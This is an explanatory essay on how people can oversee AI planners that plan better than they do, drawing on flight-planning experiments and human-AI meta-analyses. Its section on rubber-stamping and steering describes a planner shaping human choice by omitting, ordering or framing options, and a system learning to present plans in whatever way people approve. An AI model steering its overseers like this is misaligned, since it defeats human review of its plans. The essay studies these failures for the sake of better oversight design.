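# Choosing, editing or constraining: how people can share planning with an AI that plans better than they do

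## Three ways to divide planning between a person and an AI

A plan, such as an aircraft's route, a course of medical treatment or a schedule for a building site, is a series of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal. AI systems now write many such plans, and on some tasks they write better ones than the people responsible for the result. Those people can hand over the planning completely, or do it themselves and accept a worse plan. They can also share it with the AI in three ways, by choosing one of several finished plans, editing a plan the AI has drafted, or setting limits before the AI plans.

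The *planner* is the AI system that generates or completes the plans, and the *selector* is the person who chooses, edits or sets limits. An arrangement between them should use the planner's skill while leaving a person able to stop a bad plan. It can do one very well and the other very badly, so the two need separate measures.

### One flight, five arrangements

An airline dispatcher needs to reroute a flight already in the air because a line of thunderstorms is growing across its path. A good route balances distance from the storm against fuel, turbulence and arrival time. (Researchers have given pilots much the same problem.) The dispatcher and an AI could split the work in at least five ways.

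The dispatcher can draw the route by hand and have the software check it for problems. The software might warn that the third leg passes too close to a storm cell, and the dispatcher then redraws the leg or overrides the warning.

The dispatcher can instead begin with *constraints*, conditions a person sets in advance that any plan must meet, such as staying forty miles from every storm cell and landing with an hour of fuel left. The AI then looks for the best route that meets them, so the dispatcher uses most of their judgement before any route exists.

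With a *menu*, the AI presents a few complete plans and the dispatcher picks one. The options might be to fly north of the storm, fly south of it or wait for a gap. With a *draft*, the AI writes a single route, and the dispatcher can move a waypoint or change an altitude before sending it to the crew.

Finally, the AI can plan alone and send the route straight to the cockpit. People still have a role in this arrangement. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the most automated industrial systems still need people to supervise and adjust them, even though the classic aim of automation is to replace human control and planning.

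| Arrangement | Who generates the plan | Who judges it | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine as critic | Dispatcher | Machine, then dispatcher | Dispatcher |
| Constraints | AI, inside the dispatcher's limits | AI checks the limits; dispatcher may check the route | Dispatcher, mostly in advance |
| Menu | AI | Dispatcher | Dispatcher, if "none of these" is an option |
| Draft | AI, then dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher |
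| AI alone | AI | AI | Nobody, until the route is in use |

How useful it is to be able to reject every plan depends on the *fallback*, which is whatever happens if the selector does so. If the storm is ten minutes away and the fallback is to draw a route from scratch, most dispatchers will take a mediocre route from the menu. Constraints rule out every plan that breaks a limit, but a bad plan that stays within the limits goes through unless someone looks at it.

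### The levels of automation

This way of dividing a decision goes back to research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation that engineers still cite. The familiar wording comes from a later book by Sheridan and is reprinted in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a NASA paper on crewed spacecraft by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. From level 7 up the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the human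 afterwards.

Level 3 is a menu. This design has become common in at least one field, software for exploring data visually. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) counts 20 systems out of 36 in which the computer offers a few options. Levels 4 and 5 come close to a draft, except that the person can only approve or refuse the suggestion, not change it. None of the levels corresponds to setting constraints.

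A deeper problem is that the scale is a single line. Proud and colleagues noticed that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes a decision while levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out, and they replaced the line with four separate scales, for observing, analysing, deciding and acting. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, went further and called the old scale "mind-limiting", because on one line every gain in automation is a loss of human control. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for a lot of both. One can measure whether a particular arrangement achieves this.

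### Capability recovered

*Capability recovered* is the share of the gap between the person alone and the AI alone that the joint arrangement closes:

capability recovered = (joint − human) / (AI − human)

Suppose that dispatchers working alone produce routes that average 60 points out of 100, the AI alone averages 90, and dispatchers choosing from the AI's menus average 84. The menus close 24 points of the 30-point gap, so capability recovered is 0.8. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a similar result from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction closed 14 points of the 18-point gap, so capability recovered was 0.78.

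If capability recovered is above 1, the pair beat the AI, so the person must have added something that the planner lacked. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports such a result from 1,600 people playing a game about a forest fire. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI scored every burning tile, and the system greyed out those that scored too far below the best. With the cut-off at its best setting, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI by itself. Using the game's reward, which counts tiles lost to fire, capability recovered comes to about 1.06. The players gave up some freedom, since they could not pick a greyed-out tile however sure they were. The study also used a toy game in which players chose between single moves, whereas a dispatcher would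 choose between whole plans.

A value below 0 means the person would have done better without the AI. If the dispatchers with menus had averaged 54, capability recovered would be −0.2. This can happen when people follow bad suggestions, or when sharing the work takes more effort than it saves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task. They did worse when person and computer generated the options together than when either generated them alone.

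The formula works only when the AI is clearly better than the person. On a bird-identification task that Vaccaro and colleagues also describe, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Working together beat either alone, but the formula gives −1.1 because its denominator, the AI's score minus the person's, is negative. A denominator close to zero is nearly as bad, because a point or two of noise in the joint score then changes the result greatly.

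### Catch rate

Capability recovered is an average over all plans, good and bad. The *catch rate* is the share of bad AI plans that the selector rejects or repairs. Measuring it requires knowing which plans were bad. One way to do this is to plant faults, which means slipping in deliberately flawed plans and seeing whether the selector notices.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 90 of 100 AI routes are good and score 100 points each, while the other 10 are bad and score nothing. The AI alone then averages 90, as before. Whenever the dispatcher rejects a route, they use their own plan, which scores 60.

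| Dispatcher | Bad routes rejected (of 10) | Good routes rejected (of 90) | Joint score | Capability recovered | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 2 | 0 | 91.2 | 1.04 | 0.2 |
| Careful | 6 | 24 | 84 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Strict | 8 | 40 | 78.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 1.0 |

The strict dispatcher catches four times as many bad routes as the lenient one but recovers far less of the AI's skill, because strict review also rejects more good routes. Capability recovered can mislead when reported alone, since a dispatcher who approves every route without reading it scores 1.0 (top row). The catch rate has the same problem, since a dispatcher who rejects every route catches all the bad ones (bottom row).

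Better judgement avoids the conflict. A dispatcher who rejected all ten bad routes and no good ones would average 96, for a capability recovered of 1.2 and a catch rate of 1. Without such judgement, the right balance depends on how much harm a bad plan does. In the table, a bad route scores zero. If it scored −300 because it put the aircraft in danger, the AI alone would average 60, no better than the dispatcher, and there would be no capability to recover.

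The 1999 control-task experiment shows a similar split with real people. Participants gained most when the computer carried out the decisions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, people who no longer did that part of the job themselves recovered less well. Someone who tested the designs only without failures would have chosen the one that coped worst with them.

### Rubber-stamping and steering

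A low catch rate can have two different causes. The first is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving plans without checking them closely enough to notice a bad one. For example, a dispatcher who has seen two hundred good routes this month might approve the next one with barely a look because the phone is ringing. A good planner may even make rubber-stamping more likely, because checking its plans so rarely turns up a problem.

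*Steering* is the planner's influence over the choice through what it offers, omits, orders, describes or argues. Even a careful dispatcher may be steered. A dispatcher might spend ten minutes comparing three routes, read every note and pick the best of the three, when the planner has left out a fourth route that was better than any of them. Or the planner might list all four, but put the one it ranks highest at the top and mention turbulence only in its notes on the others. Steering need not be intentional. A system that learned from past approvals could learn to present plans in whatever way people tend to approve.

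Rubber-stampers approve plans without scrutinizing them, while steered selectors scrutinize plans but are misled. When an arrangement lets bad plans through, giving the person more time and fewer interruptions may fix rubber-stamping. It will do little about steering, because the person will spend the extra time studying material that the planner chose. Checking for the usual signs of diligence, such as long reading times and plenty of questions, will not reveal steering either.

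Every menu allows some steering, because whoever narrows the options has already made part of the decision. In the forest-fire game, players did better because the AI hid most of the bad moves. If the AI's scores had been badly wrong, the same greyed-out tiles would have stopped the players from correcting its mistakes.

### How human-AI combinations have done so far

The broadest evidence on whether a person and an AI do better together comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than whichever of the two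 was better alone by 0.23.

The results behind that average differed sharply depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were stronger, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI but still beat people alone by 0.74. This second case applies to someone who shares work with an AI that plans better than they do. Dividing 0.74 by the sum of 0.74 and 0.54 suggests that the combinations recovered somewhat more than half of the gap between people and the AI, but this is a rough estimate, and the two figures come from different comparisons.

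Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so performance depended a good deal on that skill. Their hypothesis fits the hotel review and bird experiments, where the same design gave opposite results. They add that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, regardless of performance. In those cases, if the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, the aim is to narrow the gap rather than remove the person.

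Most of these experiments used AI from before the spread of large language models. There was some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

The successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support the hope. It covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the data, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it drops to 0.20 without eight outliers. The study includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its evidence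 lags behind the models people use today.

Neither analysis is specifically about planning. In the 2024 data, about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, such as deciding whether a review was fake. Typically, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer to the same question. With a menu or a draft, the AI instead generates plans and the person judges them. Only three experiments in the 2024 data had assigned separate sub-tasks to each side in advance, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better, both against people alone and against the better partner. This is encouraging for the shared designs, but it is a correlation across very different experiments, and something else those experiments had in common may explain the advantage.

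## Comparing the three designs on one task

The fairest way to compare these designs is to give different people the same problem and vary only what the computer does for them. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports such an experiment with thirty airline pilots, who each rerouted four flights around bad weather. The planner was an optimisation program from the early 1990s, far weaker than a current AI system, but it was better than many of the pilots at finding efficient routes. It also had one serious flaw, so the experiment is a good test of how selectors behave when a useful planner goes wrong.

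### Thirty pilots and four flights

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each spent about three hours on the experiment, half of it learning the software. One screen showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed fuel, time and turbulence for each leg of a route.

Ten pilots, the sketching group, drew their own routes by clicking on the navigational points they wanted to fly over, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times. The ten in the constraints group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The ten in the suggestion group had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case loaded. It found that route under the strictest limits, which allowed no turbulence or rain. The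 researchers told these pilots they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

The sketching group therefore made their own plans, and the computer checked the figures. The suggestion group had something close to a draft, and neither group had a menu of plans to choose from. Pilots who saw a suggestion could still do everything the sketchers could, so any difference between the groups came from how the extra help affected them.

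All thirty pilots worked through the cases in the same order while talking aloud. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. A "class" of route is a general direction, such as north of the storm. A pilot counts as exploring a class only if they put a flight plan for it on the screen.

| | Sketching | Constraints | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
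| Case 1: explored more than one class | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: took the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: explored more than one class | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one class | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: took the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored more than one class | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the computer's route was good

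The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, faced a solid line of thunderstorms that rose higher than the aircraft could climb. All thirty pilots went north of it. The computer's northern route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the storm. Nearly all the pilots who could get a route from the computer took that one. Only two of the sketchers chose it, while six stayed further north to leave more room. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

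Some of that gap is expected, because a pilot who draws a route from scratch has many northern routes to choose from and would match the computer's only by coincidence. But the sketchers also looked more widely: four of them worked out routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other twenty pilots did. Smith, McCoy and colleagues quote one pilot from the suggestion group in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment. Without drawing another route, he compared the computer's route with the original, checked the radar and the winds, and concluded, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now."

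This did no harm. Layton and colleagues thought all the northern routes were reasonable, and sketching had its own drawback, since two of the sketchers turned off the original route later than they should have and used more fuel.

That drawback was clearer on the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The pilots could pass the storm on either side. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds.

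The other groups did better because the computer gave them the better route, not because they checked the wind more carefully. Only three pilots in the constraints group looked at the wind at all, compared with seven of the sketchers. The computer may have found the better route by luck, since it searched for the shortest route rather than the one that used the least fuel, and according to Smith and colleagues the two detours were almost the same length.

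Treating the sketchers as people working alone gives a rough measure of the gain, although they did have the computer's fuel and time estimates. Six of the ten sketchers took the better side, and the computer always suggested the better side. Nine pilots in the constraints group took it, which closed three quarters of the gap, for a capability recovered of 0.75. The suggestion group closed the whole gap. The groups were so small that one pilot choosing differently would change either figure by 0.25.

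### When the computer's route was poor

The researchers chose the third case because the computer's suggestion was bad. The flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio through storms scattered over a wide area. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells. The forecast showed a gap there, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile and the two cells could have grown together. A western route was better, though it meant some moderate turbulence late in the flight.

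The limits on turbulence and rain made matters worse. The program returned the eastern route when a pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, and the western one when a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. So a pilot who set the strictest limits, presumably to get the safest route, got the more dangerous of the two. The limits applied to the forecast weather and did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong.

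Everyone in the suggestion group saw the eastern route first, and four of the ten accepted it. Three pilots in the constraints group also chose it, and one sketcher drew it without any suggestion from the computer.

At least three of the four pilots who accepted the bad route must have had an alternative on the screen, because nine of the ten pilots in the suggestion group explored more than one class of route, more than in either of the other groups (p < 0.022). Several pilots went wrong in the same way. They noted the computer's eastern route, produced a western one to compare with it, and dropped the western one when they found turbulence in the last third of the flight. No other option occurred to them, so they went back to the eastern route.

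Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, which means rejecting an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing all its pros and cons. These pilots rejected the western route this way and then accepted the eastern one more or less by default. They showed no sign of asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

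This was closer to steering than to rubber-stamping. The pilots worked hard, but much of the work went into finding fault with the alternative.

Case 3 works as a planted fault because the researchers knew the suggestion was poor. The suggestion group's catch rate was 0.6. The constraints group has no comparable figure because the limits its pilots typed in determined whether they saw the bad route.

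Layton and colleagues stress in their conclusion that a design could induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept it. Both claims rest on a comparison of four pilots in ten with one in ten, and groups that small cannot establish a difference of that size. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need thirty to forty pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 40% also overstates the suggestion's effect, because one sketcher in ten chose the same plan without it.

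The order of the cases may also have affected the results. Everyone reached Case 3 after two flights on which the computer's route had been fine, so pilots in the suggestion group may have learned to trust it. Their results in Case 3 could reflect that trust, the effect of seeing a suggestion first, or both.

### Why drawing a route made pilots doubt the forecast

Layton and colleagues look at what each version of the software led pilots to do, rather than calling all this over-reliance. They think that label is too shallow because it doesn't identify anything a designer could change.

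The clearest example comes from Case 1, at Dupree, South Dakota. From there a pilot could continue east to Redwood Falls, Minnesota, well clear of the storm, or save distance by turning southeast towards Sioux Falls. The sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time. When they zoomed in to choose the leg out of Dupree, they saw that the Sioux Falls leg ran close to the edge of the forecast storm. This made them wonder what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast, and one said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

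Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other groups never looked closely at that choice. They saw a finished route on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the airways it followed, and it looked fine. On this account, they overlooked the choice because the computer had already decided which way to turn at Dupree, not because they were lazy or unusually trusting. Making that decision themselves had led the sketchers to doubt the forecast.

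The evidence for this explanation is what the pilots said as they worked and which displays they opened. In Case 1, all ten sketchers displayed the airways, while only five pilots in the suggestion group did. That fits the explanation well, but the explanation came after the results. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not expect this in Case 1, where they admit they had overlooked the uncertainty themselves. A direct test would give pilots a finished route and make some of them step through it leg by leg. If the explanation is right, those pilots should start to doubt the forecast too.

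Planning leg by leg can also lead a pilot to a poor route, as it did for the one sketcher who chose the eastern route in Case 3. At Pueblo, Colorado, he headed for Amarillo because the way towards Tucumcari lay closer to a storm. From Amarillo he chose Wichita Falls, which took him between the two severe cells. Each choice made sense locally, but he never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. He had also planned the start of the flight using the forecast map when he needed the current weather, which showed no storms south of Pueblo. Afterwards he too said that the western route was clearly better.

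Other sketchers also struggled in Case 3. Two made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another chose a route around the eastern side of the whole storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. Involvement helped the sketchers when the next step drew their attention to what mattered, but in Case 3 it sometimes led them to focus on the wrong thing.

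### Offering the best plan of each class

As a remedy, Layton and colleagues propose a menu in which the computer would show the best route in each class, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it. The computer would still do the searching, which the sketchers often did badly. The pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between the routes, and might then ask which was better if the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes on offer, and so miss a better one that the computer had overlooked or fail to notice that one of its suggestions was poor.

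The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, is the kind of problem that suits such a menu. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast. Going north was quicker, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm. Going south took three more minutes and 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude, with no reliable difference between the groups. Both directions were reasonable, but the pilots disagreed about how much fuel and time the extra safety was worth, and a planner that offered only the shortest route would have made that choice for them.

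Layton and colleagues did not test the menu, and their results give some reason to doubt that it would help. In Case 3 most of the suggestion group had already worked out a second class of route, which gave them a menu of two, and four of the ten still chose the bad one. They might have done better if the computer had shown both routes as equals, since they seem to have treated the eastern route as a fallback. But the western route would still have had its patch of turbulence, and a pilot who rejects routes on a single criterion could have rejected it again.

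In Case 1, a menu with the best northern route and the best southern one would have included the computer's northern route, which ran close to the storm. It would have left out the wider northern routes that six of the sketchers preferred, because the computer judged routes by length and these were longer. Making options distinct therefore depends on what the planner measures, and this planner did not measure the margin for error.

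The paper contains several other ideas. The software could warn pilots when a route came too close to a developing storm, or leave such routes out of its suggestions. A crew and a dispatcher could check each other's routes. The map could also dim every airway that broke the pilot's limits and let the pilot draw a route through the rest, so that the pilot still decided each leg but had fewer options to search. A minimum distance from storms would probably have ruled out the eastern route in Case 3, but designers have to know about a weakness before they can write a rule for it, and in Case 1 even the designers had missed the weakness.

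### Dispatchers and later practice

Members of the same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the two experiments as identical apart from the participants. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both the pilot and dispatcher experiments.

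A system is brittle if it works well in the situations its designers had in mind and fails in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton write that designers may fail to foresee a situation, misjudge how the system will behave in one, knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money, or make a mistake in building what they intended. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to an expert. The 1997 paper's main finding is that a suggestion shown early, while the expert is still working out the problem, affects how they read the situation as well as how they compare the options. A poor suggestion can push the expert towards a poor decision, so the safeguard may fail in the situations it is meant for.

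These experiments do not isolate the effect of timing. Pilots in the constraints group saw the computer's route later than those in the suggestion group, but they also chose the limits that produced it, and either difference could have mattered. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the computer should wait until the person has formed a view.

The suggestion group did best in Case 2, when the computer was right, and worst in Case 3, when it was wrong. The control-task experiment of 1999 showed a similar split, which automation researchers call the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe it as a pattern from a meta-analysis in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but does more damage when it fails. They were replying to Jamieson and Skraaning,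 who had questioned whether the effect applies to complex real-world settings, and argued that the evidence against it was not a proper test. The flight-planning experiment falls between the laboratory and the real world. Its participants were professionals and the weather in Case 3 came from real data, but the participants worked at a desktop computer and had no passengers.

Airlines have since started using planners of this kind. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI routing system, in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, such as a small change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. The dispatchers clearly did not approve everything, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often they caught bad suggestions,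 so it cannot show whether they did better than the pilots in Case 3.

Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes software that comes closer to the proposed menu. Dispatchers used to compare routes using estimates, and the new version fully calculates several routes at once. That should make the comparison more accurate, but it will give dispatchers a wider choice only if the routes differ meaningfully. A dispatcher who gets three fully calculated routes, all passing close to the northern edge of a storm, is in much the same position as the pilots who accepted the computer's route in Case 1.

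## How many plans to offer and how different they should be

The value of a menu of plans depends on how many there are, how much they vary in quality, and how well whoever is choosing can tell which are better. A short formula combines these three factors.

### What a menu is worth

Suppose the quality of the planner's plans follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The selector rates each of n plans and picks the one with the highest rating. How well this works depends on the selector's *judging accuracy*, r, the correlation between the selector's rating of a plan before it runs and the plan's actual quality. A selector with an r of 1 always picks the best plan, and one with an r of 0 does no better than picking at random.

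If the ratings follow a bell curve too, the highest of them will on average lie e(n) standard deviations above the mean rating, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts this at 0.85 for three draws and 1.16 for five, and for ten it is 1.54. The plan itself will be less exceptional than its rating, because part of the rating is error. On average, a plan rated one standard deviation above the mean is only r standard deviations better than the mean. So:

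expected gain = r × e(n) × σ

*What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (Liu and Chamberlain, 2019) derives an equivalent formula for companies deciding which product changes to launch. This version also shows that a selector who overrates every plan by the same amount chooses just as well, because the ranking stays the same.

The table gives the expected gain over an average plan, in standard deviations.

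| Plans on the menu | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.49 | 1.87 |

If an AI's routes around a storm delay a flight by 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the dispatcher's r is 0.5, choosing from five routes cuts the expected delay by 5.8 minutes, to about 34. Choosing from ten cuts it by 7.7 minutes, to about 32. The five extra routes save 1.9 minutes but give the dispatcher twice as much to read. Adding a third route saves 85 seconds, adding a fifth saves 40 seconds and adding a tenth saves only 16.

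Some plans take far longer than that to read. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed short proposals for research on language models, some written by people and some by an AI. They spent about 32 minutes on each. At that rate, a menu of five takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to review, and a menu of ten takes 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Adding a second reader may be a better use of time than adding more plans. Two people who each rate the same five plans do as much reading as one person who rates ten. If both have an r of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings has an r of 0.63. The gain is then 0.74 standard deviations, close to the 0.77 from one person rating ten plans. When r is below about 0.38, the second reader adds more than the five extra plans do. But two people with similar training often make the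 same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

The formula measures the gain over an average plan on the menu, but many planners can rank their own plans. When they can, it is fairer to compare the selected plan with the planner's top-ranked one. The selector improves on that plan only by knowing or valuing something that the ranking leaves out. A longer menu also includes plans that the planner ranks lower, so the average quality of the options may fall.

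### The optimizer's curse

The plan a selector picks will usually turn out worse than it looked. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem.

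The optimizer's curse is milder when the options really differ in value, because the option that looks best is more likely to be the best. When the true values of three options are 1 apart, the selector picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally reported that disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader found an error in the results.

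Larger menus and less accurate judges both increase the disappointment. When estimates are right on average, the expected gap between how good the chosen plan looks and how good it is equals (1/r − r) × e(n) × σ. If the dispatcher has an r of 0.5, the best-looking of five routes appears to cause 17 minutes of delay but actually causes 34. The best-looking of ten appears to cause 9 minutes but actually causes 32. A dispatcher with an r of 0.9 choosing from five routes would underestimate the delay by only 2.5 minutes.

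*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the choice itself. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the selector already knew about plans of that kind. Here the dispatcher would multiply each estimate's distance from the 40-minute average by r², or 0.25, which changes the 17-minute estimate to a realistic 34 minutes.

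This correction leaves the ranking unchanged if every estimate is equally unreliable, but it can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the estimated delay is 25 minutes for a familiar route and 15 minutes for an unusual one, but r² is 0.9 for the familiar route and 0.25 for the unusual one. The corrected delays are about 27 and 34 minutes, so the dispatcher should choose the familiar route.

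Readers of the online introduction objected that the correction needs a sound starting estimate and a good idea of how noisy each rating is, and selectors often have neither. The right correction also depends on what the selector wants. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that estimating the winner's value accurately and choosing the best option call for different corrections.

The bell curve also leaves out a more serious danger, that a hidden fault can make a plan look better than all the others. Suppose 1% of the AI's plans have such a fault, for example a short cut between two storm cells that is safe only if the forecast is exactly right. A dispatcher who takes a single plan gets a faulty one 1% of the time. A menu of five contains at least one faulty plan 4.9% of the time and a menu of ten 9.6%, and the dispatcher will pick a faulty plan whenever one appears. With faults like these, a larger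 menu can do more harm than good, even though every extra plan helps a little under the formula.

### How much information a choice carries

A selector who picks one of five plans gives the planner at most log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one of ten gives at most 3.3 bits. A choice gives that much only if the selector is equally likely to pick each plan. If the selector picks the first of five plans 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time, a choice gives about 1.1 bits on average.

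Specifying a plan takes much more information than choosing one from a short list. A route with eight turning points and four possible directions at each is one of 65,536 routes, so specifying it takes 16 bits. A dispatcher who picks one of five routes supplies 2.3 bits, and the planner supplies the other 13.7. The choice also doesn't reveal the dispatcher's reason. A dispatcher who picks the southern route may dislike turbulence, distrust the forecast or know that an airport to the north is about to close.

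Doubling the number of plans on offer adds only one bit to the information a person can convey by choosing among them. An instruction that ruled out all but one plan in a thousand would convey about ten bits. A person with a definite requirement therefore does better to state it than to hope that one of the options meets it.

### How well people judge plans before they run

Measuring r takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the plans, including those that a selector would have turned down. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this for research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They took 24 ideas by an AI and 19 by human experts from the 2024 study, all proposing new ways of prompting language models, and assigned them at random to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then scored the papers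 without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores, out of 10, before and after the ideas were carried out, and the correlation between the scores at the two stages.

| Score | AI ideas, before → after | r, AI ideas | Human ideas, before → after | r, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
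| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, but that lead disappeared afterwards. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It matters more for menus that reviewers' initial overall scores had almost no correlation with how well the AI ideas worked out.

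These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval for the overall r on AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so reviewers may still have a modest ability to judge them. The final scores are also noisy measures of quality, since reviewers disagree and some researchers do better experiments than others. This noise pushes the measured r towards zero. But each score before the work was an average over two to four reviewers, so a selector working alone would probably do worse.

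Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once they saw the experiments, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, and six called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out those six.

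The optimizer's curse may explain part of the drop, because the AI ideas had already been selected for how promising they looked on paper. In the 2024 study, the AI generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and a language model picked the most promising, while each human expert submitted a single idea.

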